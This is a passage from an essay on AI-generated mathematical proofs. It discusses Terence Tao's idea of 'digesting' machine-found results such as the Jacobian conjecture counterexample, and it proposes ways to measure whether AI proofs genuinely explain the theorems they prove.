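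| Publication | Referees and other mathematicians absorb and accept it | Not yet |
| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks in its most natural form, with the best proof instead of the first | Not yet |

Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. He warns that writers can polish an exposition too much. When a person has written a proof, readers can often tell where the difficulty lies from an apology or an unusually careful lemma. If polishing makes every step look equally easy, readers may get through the proof quickly and learn little.

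In the past, progress towards one aim of mathematics usually helped with the others. People who solved a hard problem tended to invent a technique, train students in it and write textbooks about it. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable way to judge the health of a field. Tao fears that this will change, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. If AI companies try to solve as many problems as possible, the number solved could rise sharply while theory-building, teaching and textbook writing lag behind.

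Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example in a Mastodon post on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Engineers and weather forecasters already use the equations successfully, so a solution would hardly affect their work. The problem mattered mainly because work on it could produce new mathematics, and Tao worried that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil that.

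By 20 November, Tao (2026) had ranked three newer AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The most digested was a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can blow up. Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof ranked second. Its paper still needed work, but its strategy was clear. It uses a computer to construct an approximate solution that blows up, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. The Riemann proof was the least digested. All three have a Lean proof, so Tao's ranking measures something that formal verification does not.

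### Digesting a machine's result

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture took moments to check, but the check does not explain where the map came from. Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), published on 21 July, starts by restating the conjecture's condition more intuitively. A non-zero determinant means that the map has an inverse near every point, so the counterexample is a map that has local inverses everywhere but no global inverse.

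The simpler counterexample in clock arithmetic with only 0 and 1, *x* → *x* + *x*², shows what else a digestion can add. Anyone can check that it works, but it looks like an accident. The explanation is that in clock arithmetic with a prime number *p* of values, *xᵖ* = *x* for every number *x*, while the derivative of *xᵖ* is *pxᵖ*⁻¹, which counts as 0. The map

*x* → *x* − *xᵖ*

therefore has a derivative of 1 but sends every number to 0. With *p* = 2 this is the original map, because −1 and 1 are the same there. The explanation turns one example into infinitely many. It also shows why the trick fails for ordinary numbers, where no positive power of *x* has a derivative that is always 0.

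Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, says that dozens of papers building on the Jacobian counterexample appeared within a week, many written with AI. But Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, does not think Tao's post shows a role for people. Tao disclosed that the post reported thoughts generated by AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copies each one's moves against the other, and may win a game without understanding it.

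The comparison is unfair to Tao, who had the ability to judge the explanations before publishing them. But if Weinreich is right about where the thoughts came from, they are some evidence that AI can help explain a result as well as find one. It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed, because Tao chose what to ask and what to keep.

Experts have also come to understand OpenAI's October proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and it took them no more than two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Its use of familiar ideas probably made it easier to understand than a proof with new concepts would have been. Other results are less fully understood. Tao titled a post about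 another counterexample *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026).

### What an explanatory proof would show about the solver

A system that produces an unreadable proof may still understand the mathematics. Lean requires every detail, so even a simple idea can take many lines of code. Alpöge also said he had not yet had time to look for a shorter argument. A system that submits an exhaustive search for the chessboard puzzle may also know the colour argument, but an examiner would have to ask for it to find out.

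A short, explanatory and reusable proof of a new theorem would be better evidence of understanding. A search that stops at the first valid proof does not select for proofs that also help with other problems. Shortness alone is not enough, since a proof can be short because it omits the explanation or cites a powerful theorem. If developers reward models for short proofs, shortness will also become a worse sign of understanding, as Goodhart's law predicts.

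An examiner could test whether the explanation is reusable by asking, after the colour argument, what happens if the two missing squares have different colours. The numbers of black and white squares are then equal, so the argument no longer rules out a covering, but it does not prove that one exists. A solver who understands the argument should say so and look for another idea, such as drawing a closed path that visits every square of the board once. Colours alternate along this path, so removing a black and a white square leaves stretches that each have an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover.

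Huiberts (2026) insists in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem should at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. A model could also be asked to do this for its own proof, and a correct answer would show some grasp of how the proof relates to the rest of mathematics.

The nearest existing measure is probably First Proof's exposition score, which was often poor even for correct solutions. It reflects referees' opinions of the writing, not whether a reader could then solve a related problem. Mathematicians have had mixed results reusing AI-generated proofs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, the mathematicians already working on the project found it easier to discard the code and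 start again, still with help from AI. Mathematicians did, however, build on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

No published experiment seems to measure how well AI proofs explain the theorems they prove. Researchers could give some mathematicians an AI system's proof of a new theorem and others an expert's proof of it, then compare how many related problems each group solves in a fixed time. They could also test the system itself by giving it the same problems with and without its earlier proof and measuring how much computation the proof saves.
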